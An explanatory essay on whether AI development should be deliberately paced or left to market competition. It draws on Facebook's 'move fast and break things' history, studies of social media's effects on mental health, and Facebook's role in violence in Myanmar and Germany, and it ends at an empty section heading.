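# Should AI progress be steered or left to market pace? The debate and the record of "move fast and break things"

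## What is the dispute about, and where did the motto come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2020s, at a pace set mostly by competition among the companies that build it. People disagree about whether this should continue. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, four of the largest AI developers, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within two days, President Trump had rejected the idea, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, technology investors were also warning that a slowdown would let foreign rivals catch up.

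One side of the dispute favours *market pace*, the speed of development and release that results when each company follows its own commercial incentives under general law. The other favours *steering*, which means deliberately influencing the speed or direction of a technology through law, agreement, funding or professional norms. Both sides argue over the precedent of Facebook, which grew from a student project into a service for more than a billion people under the motto "move fast and break things". The phrase has since become shorthand for releasing a product first and dealing with the consequences afterwards.

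### Speed of what?

People who talk about the speed of AI may mean any of three things. *Capability progress* is improvement in what the strongest AI models (the trained programs underneath products such as ChatGPT) can do, whether or not anyone releases them. *Deployment* is making a model available for use, inside a company or to the public. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through the economy as people and organisations adopt it. A company might finish training a model in March, let its own engineers use it in April and sell it to the public in July. A hospital might start using it for discharge letters three years later.

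Only a handful of *frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time, drive capability progress. There are few of them largely because the work takes so much *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Diffusion, by contrast, depends on millions of separate decisions by hospitals, schools, law firms and households.

A policy can slow one of these without slowing the others. If a government requires safety tests before a public release, it delays deployment, but the lab can keep training the next model. A cap on compute would slow capability progress, but the hospital could still adopt a model that already exists. So wanting AI in every clinic as soon as possible is compatible with wanting the frontier to advance more slowly.

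Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took roughly that position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote both that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that labs must improve their models more slowly. He calls this *pacing*, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily halting them. A *pause* is a temporary halt to improving them.

The three speeds affect each other. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their own successors. If so, a lab that deploys a model only to its own researchers may still be speeding up capability progress, and a rule that covered only public products would not apply to that deployment.

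The dispute is also about the direction of AI progress. With the same researchers and chips, a lab can make its models better at writing software, reading scans or persuading shoppers, or it can study why the models sometimes do things nobody asked for. A government that funds the last of these changes that direction, but may not change the speed of progress. A slowdown does not by itself redirect research, and it is only worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time. Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weaker models of the time. He came to support slowing down once he believed that an extra year or two of research on current models would be useful.

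### The rules that market pace already includes

Government policy affects every AI company, though the phrase "market pace" may suggest a natural speed that AI would reach without it. In 2022 the United States Congress voted about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, which over time adds to the supply of compute. That October the American government began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which holds back Chinese labs and deprives American chipmakers of customers. Patent law, immigration rules for engineers and planning permission for data centres also affect the pace, some speeding it up and others slowing it down.

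Liability law also alters the market pace, although that is not its purpose, because a company that expects to pay for its failures has a reason to test for longer. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, is among the best-known opponents of a slowdown imposed by government. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, to discipline AI companies. In the European Union, strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the damage that a defective product causes, and the injured person need not prove that the producer was careless.

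Liability matters here because of *externalities*, the costs and benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. If a lab releases a model and criminals use it to break into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear the cost, and none of it appears in the lab's accounts unless a court orders the lab to pay. Benefits spill over too, as when a lab publishes a new method that its rivals can use for free. A company that looks only at its own accounts will give too little weight to both effects, and it isn't obvious in advance which is larger.

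So the choice between market pace and steering is one of degree. People in the debate disagree about how much to add to existing rules and which of the three speeds to aim for, but hardly anyone wants no law at all or wants officials to decide every release.

### The motto at Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in 2004. The earliest written uses of the motto that Popik collected in *Move fast and break things* date from 2009. The first, a tweet from that June, refers to the motto in the past tense, though Facebook was still using it. In an interview that October, Zuckerberg said the phrase was his main instruction to his developers, and added that anyone who wasn't breaking things was moving too slowly. Facebook then had 300 million users. By the spring of 2012, the words hung on posters all over the company's campus, next to "Done is better than perfect" (Fortune, 2012).

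The best-known statement of the idea is in Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), which the company had to file with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. The document, filed on 1 February, includes a letter in which Zuckerberg set out five values for prospective shareholders. Under "Move Fast" he quoted the motto and explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". He argued that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missing opportunities. Facebook was already a very large company, with 845 million monthly users, when he recommended this habit to investors.

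People inside Facebook interpreted the motto in different ways. Andrew Bosworth, one of the company's longest-serving executives, wrote on his website, in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, that outsiders had often misunderstood it. He compared Facebook to a hiker who has climbed the nearest hill, sees higher mountains beyond, and has to go down into the valley to reach them. Facebook had succeeded as a network for college students and risked losing them when it opened to everyone. Bosworth took the motto to mean being willing to break a good product for the sake of a great one, and he denied that this required sacrificing quality. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* cites old footage in which Zuckerberg gives a looser version, telling a lecture hall that it is more useful to make things happen and "apologize later" than to get every detail right first.

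Zuckerberg retired the motto at Facebook's developer conference on 30 April 2014 and replaced it with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). He explained that fixing bugs "was slowing us down", the news agency AP reported. In an interview with the podcast Masters of Scale (2018), he said Facebook had at first put up with some faults to learn faster what its users wanted, but eventually its engineers were spending more time on repairs than they had saved by hurrying.

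In *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, a critical essay published two months after the change, Hoffmann (2014) noted this appeal to efficiency. Zuckerberg had weighed one disadvantage to Facebook against another. Some of the breakage had also affected outside programmers, whose apps stopped working whenever Facebook changed the interfaces they relied on. The Next Web (2014) reported that he promised them two years of stability for the core interfaces and repairs to major bugs within 48 hours. But Facebook needed those programmers, so it had a commercial reason to care about them.

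Nine years after the phrase was retired, Meyer (2023) wrote about its return in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*.

### Ship early, measure, repair

The slogan referred to a way of making software that engineers took seriously and that was a good deal more careful than the slogan suggested. Older software companies sold finished programs that customers installed on their own machines, so a mistake remained until the next version. Facebook ran its software on its own servers, so it could correct a mistake as quickly as it could release a change. In March 2009, one of its release engineers wrote that a change in the code could reach 175 million people in under an hour (Facebook, 2009).

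Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, in *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, described how this worked when the company had about 1,000 engineers and no separate testing department. Engineers made small changes, and a second engineer had to review every line. Tens of thousands of automated tests then checked that the change hadn't broken anything. Facebook's own employees used the new version first. In the weekly release it went to a set of internal servers, then to a few thousand machines that served about 1 per cent of real users, and then to everyone. Everybody who had contributed code had to be online during the release in case something failed, and for the daily releases at least, the system removed the code of anyone who wasn't. Engineers could undo a single change without affecting the rest, or switch off a new feature with a tool called Gatekeeper.

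The same tool allowed A/B tests, in which a company shows some users a new version of a page and others the old one, then compares what they do. Zuckerberg told Masters of Scale that perhaps 10,000 versions of Facebook were running at any moment, and that an engineer could try an idea on 10,000 or 50,000 people without first persuading layers of managers. He thought this suited internet software "that you can change every day", and that within a year or two, a company that released imperfect work and learned from it would be ahead of one that waited.

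The method seems to have worked by its own standards. In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) studied Facebook from 2008 to 2014 and found that neither productivity nor software quality fell as its engineering staff grew twentyfold. Several of them worked at the companies they studied, which is a reason for some caution, but they used the companies' records of code changes and not just their colleagues' impressions.

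In a talk, *Lessons Learned from Breaking Things* (Goldfein, 2013), Jocelyn Goldfein, a director of engineering, described an accident that shows why the method made sense. In her fifth week at Facebook she wrote a script to clear out old bug reports, made a copying error, and ran a test on live data. The script sent messages about 14,000 bugs to everyone who had ever followed them, and email stopped working across the company. She expected to be "tarred and feathered", but nobody told her that she should have asked permission. The engineers who ran the email system added capacity and cleared the backlog, and colleagues suggested a digest instead of a separate email for each bug.

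That reaction is hard to criticize, because the accident met the four conditions for safe trial and error. The fault was *minor*, since the company lost some working time but the website stayed up. It was *visible*, because hundreds of unwanted emails are difficult to overlook. It was *reversible*, and little damage remained once engineers had cleared the queue. And it was *borne by the maker*, because the people who suffered worked for the company that had chosen to take such risks.

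The damage from a fault is roughly the harm it does to one person in an hour, times the number of people it reaches, times the hours until somebody notices and undoes it, plus any harm that can't be undone. Releasing early is worthwhile when the lessons are worth more than the chance of a fault multiplied by that damage. A bug that reaches 1 per cent of users for one hour affects about one 900,000th as many user-hours as the same bug left in front of everyone for a year, which is the case for small releases and close monitoring. The fourth condition determines whether the person who chooses the speed has any reason to count the damage, not how large the damage is. Where that condition fails, there is an externality. Zuckerberg told Masters of Scale that his test for whether to let an experiment go ahead was "is this going to destroy the company?", which is a sensible question if only the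 company is at risk.

The conditions don't hold everywhere. The webcomic xkcd made this point with a list of jobs that its narrator had lost by following the motto, including surgeon, air traffic controller and pharmacist. But a firm can sometimes create the conditions itself. OANDA, the second firm that Savor and colleagues studied, handles many billions of dollars in currency trades a day, and it also released software continuously. It limited the harm from faults by first trying new code on a demonstration system where real customers traded with imaginary money. Even so, the banks that ran OANDA's software on their own machines would not accept continuous updates.

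Facebook's engineers knew that parts of their product met the conditions badly. According to Feitelson and colleagues, the engineers held code that touched on privacy to a stricter standard, and the risk of privacy breaches was why Facebook, unlike some internet companies, did not let them release changes whenever they liked. Nobody can take back a private photograph once strangers have seen it. Feitelson and colleagues also wrote that a small error in the formula that ranks stories in a user's news feed "would be easy to miss". The site would load as usual and no alarm would go off. The A/B tests could miss problems too, because they covered what Facebook had chosen to measure, such as users' friend counts, sharing and revenue. A harm that took years to build up, or that fell on people who had never opened an account, would not have appeared in the results.

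## Did social media harm its users' mental health?

Facebook's A/B tests measured what mattered to the company, so economists had to find other ways to study how the site affected its users' moods. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show whether social media causes depression. Depressed people may spend more time online because they are depressed, and a break-up can cause both a low mood and more free time. The more convincing studies look at people who gained or lost access to social media for reasons unrelated to how they felt. They mostly find that it makes adults' mental health a little worse. Most of the public argument is about children, for whom evidence of that quality is much scarcer.

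### Facebook arrives at college

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public only in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in batches, partly because it had few servers and partly because it wanted new members to know each other. Joining required an email address from an admitted college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They dated Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and matched the dates to a health survey that colleges ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008. Their main estimate uses about 360,000 student responses.

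Suppose college A gets Facebook in the autumn of 2004 and college B gets it a year later. It would be a mistake simply to compare the two in the spring of 2005, because the colleges that came first were more selective, and their students had reported worse mental health even before Facebook arrived. Comparing college A with its own past is no better, since a bad job market might have depressed students everywhere. So the researchers subtract one change from the other:

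effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In an invented example, the share of students who feel hopeless rises from 40 to 45 per cent at A, and from 35 to 38 per cent at B, which still has no Facebook. A's share would probably have risen by three points anyway, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the other two. Comparing changes removes any lasting difference between the colleges, and subtracting B's change removes the effect of whatever happened to both. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The staggered schedule strengthens it because they can repeat the comparison with each new group of colleges. Any other cause would have to reach one group after another at the same time as Facebook.

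This comparison assumes that mental health at A and B would have changed in parallel without Facebook. Nobody can observe that directly, but Braghieri and colleagues looked for evidence against it and found no tendency for the batches to drift apart in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who answered the same survey, which doesn't require different colleges to move in parallel. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard freshman had had access to Facebook for one full semester and a senior for more than three. Students with longer exposure generally reported worse mental health.

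The arrival of Facebook raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A *standard deviation (SD)* measures how much people differ on a scale, and researchers use it as a common unit for surveys that ask different questions. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one SD of the average, so 0.085 is a small shift. It corresponds to roughly 2 more students with depression per 100, on top of the 25 who would have had it anyway, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.15.

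The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at risk of mental illness. These students also became more likely to take antidepressants or go to therapy. The effect was also larger among students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely reason is that students compared their social lives unfavorably with other people's. They found little evidence that wasting time online caused the harm.

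Students probably did feel worse after Facebook arrived, rather than just becoming more willing to admit it, because they skipped the mental health questions as often as before and did not report more eating disorders, which also carry a stigma. A more serious limitation is that Facebook had no news feed in 2005, so the study measures the effects of a product that no longer exists. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, but they had to assume that its effect neither changed nor accumulated, and their own finding about longer exposure casts doubt on that assumption.

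### Paying people to quit

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited nearly 2,900 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Because the group was chosen at random, its members should otherwise have been similar to the users who stayed. Those who quit reported feeling 0.09 SD less depressed. This is close in size to the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges, which had worsened severe depression by 0.07 SD, even though the two estimates came from quite different methods.

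A much larger experiment followed in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the study, but the company could not block the results. A random 27 per cent of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week, so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

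Quitting Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram by 0.041 SD. If 100 users were lined up from most miserable to most cheerful, leaving Facebook would move the person in the middle up by between two and three places. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the effect was equivalent to 4 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness typically have four or five times the effect of quitting Facebook, although they take more effort.

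The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. The researchers had listed 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political, and with that many, a few are likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the standard they had set. The largest effect for any group defined by age and sex was 0.111 SD, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. That fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. On Facebook, the people who gained most from quitting were over 35, which does not fit the common view that social media mainly harms the young.

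These numbers may understate the harm. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with more TikTok, YouTube and web browsing rather than with time off the phone. People who quit Facebook spent only about nine minutes a day less on their phones. The numbers may also overstate the harm. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agree to give up Facebook for $25 a week may be the ones who get least from it. An election season may also be an unusually good time to leave, although people who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more than others.

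Each person who quit social media also did so while her friends stayed on it. If part of the harm comes from missing what everyone else is doing online, quitting alone won't remove that harm and may make it worse.

### Users who would pay for the product to disappear

In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The researchers would later draw a price at random and make the offer only to students whose stated minimum it met, so anyone who exaggerated risked missing a deal they wanted. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users wanted $47.

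The researchers then asked students to consider a case in which all the participating students at their university, themselves included, had to deactivate together. Students could say whether they would want money to accept this or would pay to make it happen. In this case, the average TikTok user would pay $24, and the average Instagram user would pay $6.

A student can want $55 to leave TikTok and still be willing to pay $24 to see it gone, because if she leaves alone, everyone else still uses it. Suppose her well-being is zero when nobody around her has TikTok. She would pay $24 to reach that situation, so she is at −$24 when she and everyone else use it. She wants $55 to be the one person without it, so being left out must put her at −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, even though she would rather be at zero.

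A student's choice to use TikTok doesn't show that it makes her better off, although economists normally infer this from people's choices. It shows only that she prefers using the app to being left out, which is so unpleasant because the app is popular. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For the same reason, the hours people spend on social media and the amount they would charge to give it up alone are unreliable measures of its benefits. The trap also weakens the case for market pace here. Competition is supposed to drive out bad products by letting customers leave, but no student can buy what she would prefer, which is for everybody to leave at once.

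People who never joined are worse off too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiment, reported that 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it switched off on their campus, as would 56 per cent of those who didn't use Instagram. This is an externality in the strict sense, since the platforms left students who had chosen not to use them worse off. UNSW (2026) described a related model of how a platform can grow this way. "Instigators", who gain visibility by joining early, make life outside the platform lonelier, until "resistors" who dislike it join too.

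Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones. That seems unlikely, because the students still valued navigation apps highly when everyone stood to lose them. Fear of missing out was also the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist.

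It is less certain how many users are trapped. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would pay for a joint deactivation, but when Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without the app. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the Instagram group put the chance that a mass deactivation would happen at about 45 per cent. Students who thought it more likely were also more willing to pay, so doubt about the plan probably led the study to underestimate the trap. On average, TikTok users clearly wanted to leave together, while Instagram users were close to evenly split.

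### The argument about teenagers

The participants in the deactivation and trap experiments were all adults, and those in the rollout study were college students, but the public argument is mostly about younger people. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt started it with *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which he argued that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play and face-to-face friendship in the early 2010s. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in several countries at about that time, most sharply among girls. Haidt wants parents to withhold smartphones until age 14, schools to ban phones during the day and governments to set age limits (Geraghty and Goldstein, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, 2026).

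Timing alone is weak evidence. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson complains in *The Kids Are All Right Online* (2026) that such graphs often cover a conveniently short run of years, and that rates of mental illness rise and fall for unknown reasons. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024, argued that studies following teenagers over time tend to find that those who already have problems turn to social media more, the reverse of what he claims. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though the committee did not declare the platforms safe.

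In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. This is the critics' best-known figure. Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge replied that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link with lower well-being was stronger for girls on social media.

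The critics are right that the link is weak, but a harm that explains only 0.4 per cent of the differences in teenagers' mental health can still add up to a great many cases. If half the students in the college study had Facebook and half did not, an effect of 0.085 SD would explain only about 0.2 per cent of the differences in their mental health, yet that same effect meant 2 more depressed students in every 100. Most of what makes one teenager unhappier than another has nothing to do with phones, so even a harm that affects many teenagers can explain little of the difference. As Odgers pointed out, though, the link may not be causal.

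Haidt also argues that studies of individuals miss most of the damage. If a whole school moves its social life online, a girl without a phone loses her friends' company too, so comparing her with her classmates will make phones look harmless. The trap experiment supports this argument. The college study, however, counts against a very large effect of this kind, because it measured the effect of Facebook reaching an entire campus and found it was about the same size as when individuals quit. But that study covered college students in Facebook's first two years, and a thirteen-year-old may well depend more on what her classmates are doing.

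### Australia's age limit

Taking all of a country's children off social media together would test Haidt's argument, and Australia has gone some way towards doing this. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Children face no penalty for having one, and they can still watch YouTube without logging in.

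So far most of these children have stayed on the platforms. The government's evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before the rule took effect and about 1,000 of them three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65 per cent thought the rule had not affected them at all. Some of their activity moved to messaging and online games, and more parents were unaware that their child was using social media.

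The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. If that continues, the trap will weaken, because each child will find it easier to stay off, even if enforcement remains poor. But the survey has no comparison group, so it has the same weakness as comparing college A with its own past.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be similar except that the rule covers only the younger group. They found no clear gap in social media use at the age limit, and more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity,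 took the study as further evidence that a simple ban is ineffective.

The sample is too small for so strong a conclusion. Barnes and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use did fall among 14- and 15-year-olds, from 78 to 69 per cent, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The comparison would also miss any benefit common to both groups, and they may share some because 15- and 16-year-olds often have the same friends. Neither this study nor the official survey yet provides much evidence about mental health, because most children stayed on the platforms despite the rule. Both teams planned to survey the children again at the end of 2026.

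The evidence is reasonably good that social media slightly harms adults' mental health on average, and the harm is larger for people already prone to depression and probably for young women on Instagram. Researchers still disagree about whether the same is true of thirteen-year-olds, and about how much of the rise in teenage depression social media explains. The trap experiment suggests that people might gain more by quitting together than they have by quitting alone, but no whole school or country has tried it yet.

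## Did social media fuel violence and political division?

People also blame social media for harm to others, including some who may never have had an account. The gravest accusation concerns Myanmar, where the army began driving out the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, in August 2017. About 700,000 fled. Facebook carried a great deal of hatred against them and was slow to remove it, but nobody has measured how much of the violence this caused. Studies of other countries come closer to isolating the effects of social media, and their results vary. In Germany, online hate seems to have led to attacks on refugees. In large experiments in the United States, changing what people saw on Facebook for three months had almost no effect on their political attitudes.

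### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Only 1.1 per cent of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. The junta that had ruled for decades kept people isolated, and a SIM card cost more than $200. In 2013 a partly civilian government let two foreign companies compete with the state telephone company, and SIM card prices fell to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most of the phones they bought were smartphones.

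Most of those phones came with Facebook already installed, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that Facebook hired to examine its effects on human rights in Myanmar. Shopkeepers often set up the customer's account too, and some later used the password for extortion. By 2018 Myanmar had about 20 million Facebook users, roughly as many as it had internet users, and many of them did not know how to use a web browser or an email account. They got their news from Facebook. Users also benefited a good deal, because they could now complain about public services and organise peaceful protests in a country that had barely allowed free speech.

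Facebook had almost nobody who could read what its new users in Myanmar wrote. Reuters found that its only Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 was a contractor in Dublin, and that by 2015 there were around four for 7.3 million active users. A former reviewer in Manila said that when the team received a hate speech complaint in a language they didn't understand, they reported that they didn't know the language. In those early years, users could post in Burmese, but the system for reporting posts was in English. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) explained that over 90 per cent of phones used a local way of encoding Burmese letters that made the company's help pages unreadable. By June 2018, Facebook's main review operation for the country had about 60 people for 18 million users, and the company had no employees working in Myanmar.

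### The warnings

In July 2014, riots broke out in the city of Mandalay after a false rumour spread on Facebook and elsewhere that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman. One Buddhist and one Muslim died. The government briefly blocked Facebook. It also had a consultant arrange meetings with the company, where Facebook promised to act on fake news that officials reported by email. The consultant told Reuters that officials had to translate the posts into English first, because Facebook was "totally unprepared" for Burmese.

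Two people who knew Myanmar then travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California. In March 2015 the researcher Matt Schissler spoke to more than a dozen employees about Facebook and anti-Muslim violence. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, showed employees a doctored picture of the country's leader in a Muslim headscarf. He left thinking they had taken him seriously.

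Schissler also belonged to a private group where activists and Facebook staff discussed such problems. One member reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation and had 229 shares. Facebook answered that the photograph broke no rules. According to Reuters, an employee explained after six weeks of complaints that the activists had reported the photograph but not the words above it. In April 2018, Zuckerberg credited Facebook's systems with catching inflammatory messages the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations wrote to him, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised.

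### What the investigators found

In its August 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that senior army officers should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. The mission also called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had been less cautious five months earlier, when he told the Council of the "determining role" of social media, according to Time.

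BSR similarly found that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that posts were connected to offline violence, but that the actual relationship was "not fully understood". One interviewee said that Facebook wasn't the problem and that "the context is the problem". Another, who dealt with threats to people's lives, worried much more about Facebook removing too little content than too much.

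Facebook admitted failings twice in 2018. In August, Su wrote that "we have been too slow to prevent misinformation and hate". In November, Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) said BSR had found that Facebook had not done enough before that year to prevent people from using it to incite violence, and that the company agreed. Newspapers took this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's assessment anodyne and argued that its contents did not match that reading. Facebook had paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control.

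By then Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke the local languages. The share of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar that it had found before anyone reported it rose from only 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 to 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2018. Detection improved, but both figures exclude hate speech that neither users nor Facebook caught.

The clearest evidence about who spread the hatred came later, from the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for future trials. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found that they formed one network with clear ties to the army. The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and often posted the same material within minutes of each other. Some looked like pages about celebrities. Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind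 Facebook pages spewing hate speech* put the number of hateful items at 10,485. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the expulsions began.

### Carrying, amplifying and causing

The evidence that Facebook carried the Myanmar army's propaganda is very strong. It is less certain that Facebook also amplified it by showing hateful posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them. Amplification is plausible because the news feed favoured posts that Facebook predicted people would react to, and people often react to hatred. Facebook's internal documents describe this general problem. But the UN mission complained that the company could not supply figures for Myanmar, and outsiders still can't get them. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reported that its researchers had tried for months to measure amplification and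 given up because platforms released too little information.

The claim that Facebook caused violence is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt its simplest version. Clashes in the same region killed scores of people and displaced 140,000 in 2012, when hardly anyone was online. The state had been excluding the Rohingya since the 1960s. The mission found that the army planned and directed the 2017 attacks, and soldiers under orders don't need Facebook to know whom to attack.

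But propaganda can contribute to a massacre even if it doesn't persuade any soldiers. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), an article that draws on genocide studies, argues that most analyses cover only posts about the victims and neglect "in-group policing", the pressure on members of the majority to support the violence or keep quiet. The post about the aid worker seems to be an example, since it attacked someone for helping. If posts like that frightened people out of objecting, Facebook may have made the expulsions easier even if the army would have started them anyway. Nobody can measure that effect, because there is no comparable Myanmar without Facebook.

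On 28 April 2026, a US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Rohingya plaintiffs alleging that Facebook spurred violence in Myanmar. The court did not decide whether it had, because US law shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). In June, the plaintiffs were asking the full court to rehear the case, according to Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026).

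Hateful posts continue to appear on Facebook. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar found 232 that were serious enough for international law to permit or require restricting them. More than half disappeared within a month without the group's help, but over a third were still up a month later despite its reports and appeals. The group searched for hateful posts rather than sampling all posts, so these figures show how Facebook treats hate speech but not how common it is.

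### When Facebook went down in Germany

Cause and effect may be easier to isolate in Germany, which took in large numbers of refugees in 2015. Over two years, 3,335 attacks on refugees followed, according to the New York Times article quoted in Daring Fireball's *Research Suggests Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany* (2018). Towns where people used Facebook more had more attacks, but other differences between the towns could easily explain this.

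Müller and Schwarz (2017), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tracked how much people posted about refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. When such posts surged, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with many social media users than in otherwise similar towns with few. Lasting differences between towns can't explain this pattern, but television news might. A crime on the news could anger people everywhere, and the towns that use Facebook heavily may be the ones that react most violently to television.

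Outages help separate the effect of Facebook from that of the news. If attacks rise more in towns with heavy Facebook use during a surge of posts about refugees, either could be the cause. But when Facebook breaks down for technical reasons, people can still watch television, so if the gap between heavy-use and light-use towns closed, that would suggest Facebook was responsible. Müller and Schwarz found that outages "fully undo the correlation" between social media and hate crime. Local internet failures gave them a second test, because they cut off some towns and not others in the same week. The link was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and it did not appear for posts about subjects other than refugees.

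This is good evidence that Facebook helped to turn anti-refugee feeling into attacks, but it doesn't show exactly how. Outages stop people from reading the AfD's posts and from arranging to meet on the site, so they can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of organisation. They can't isolate the effect of the ranking formula either, because the whole site goes down at once. Major outages are also rare and usually last hours, so it is a little surprising that they would erase a whole week's correlation. Some attacks may have been delayed until the following week rather than prevented.

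A change in German law provides some independent support. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) obliges large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) linked the law to a 4 per cent fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees. It also found that anti-refugee crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The fall in toxicity is modest, but it came from a moderation rule that left the platforms available to users.

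### The 2020 election experiments

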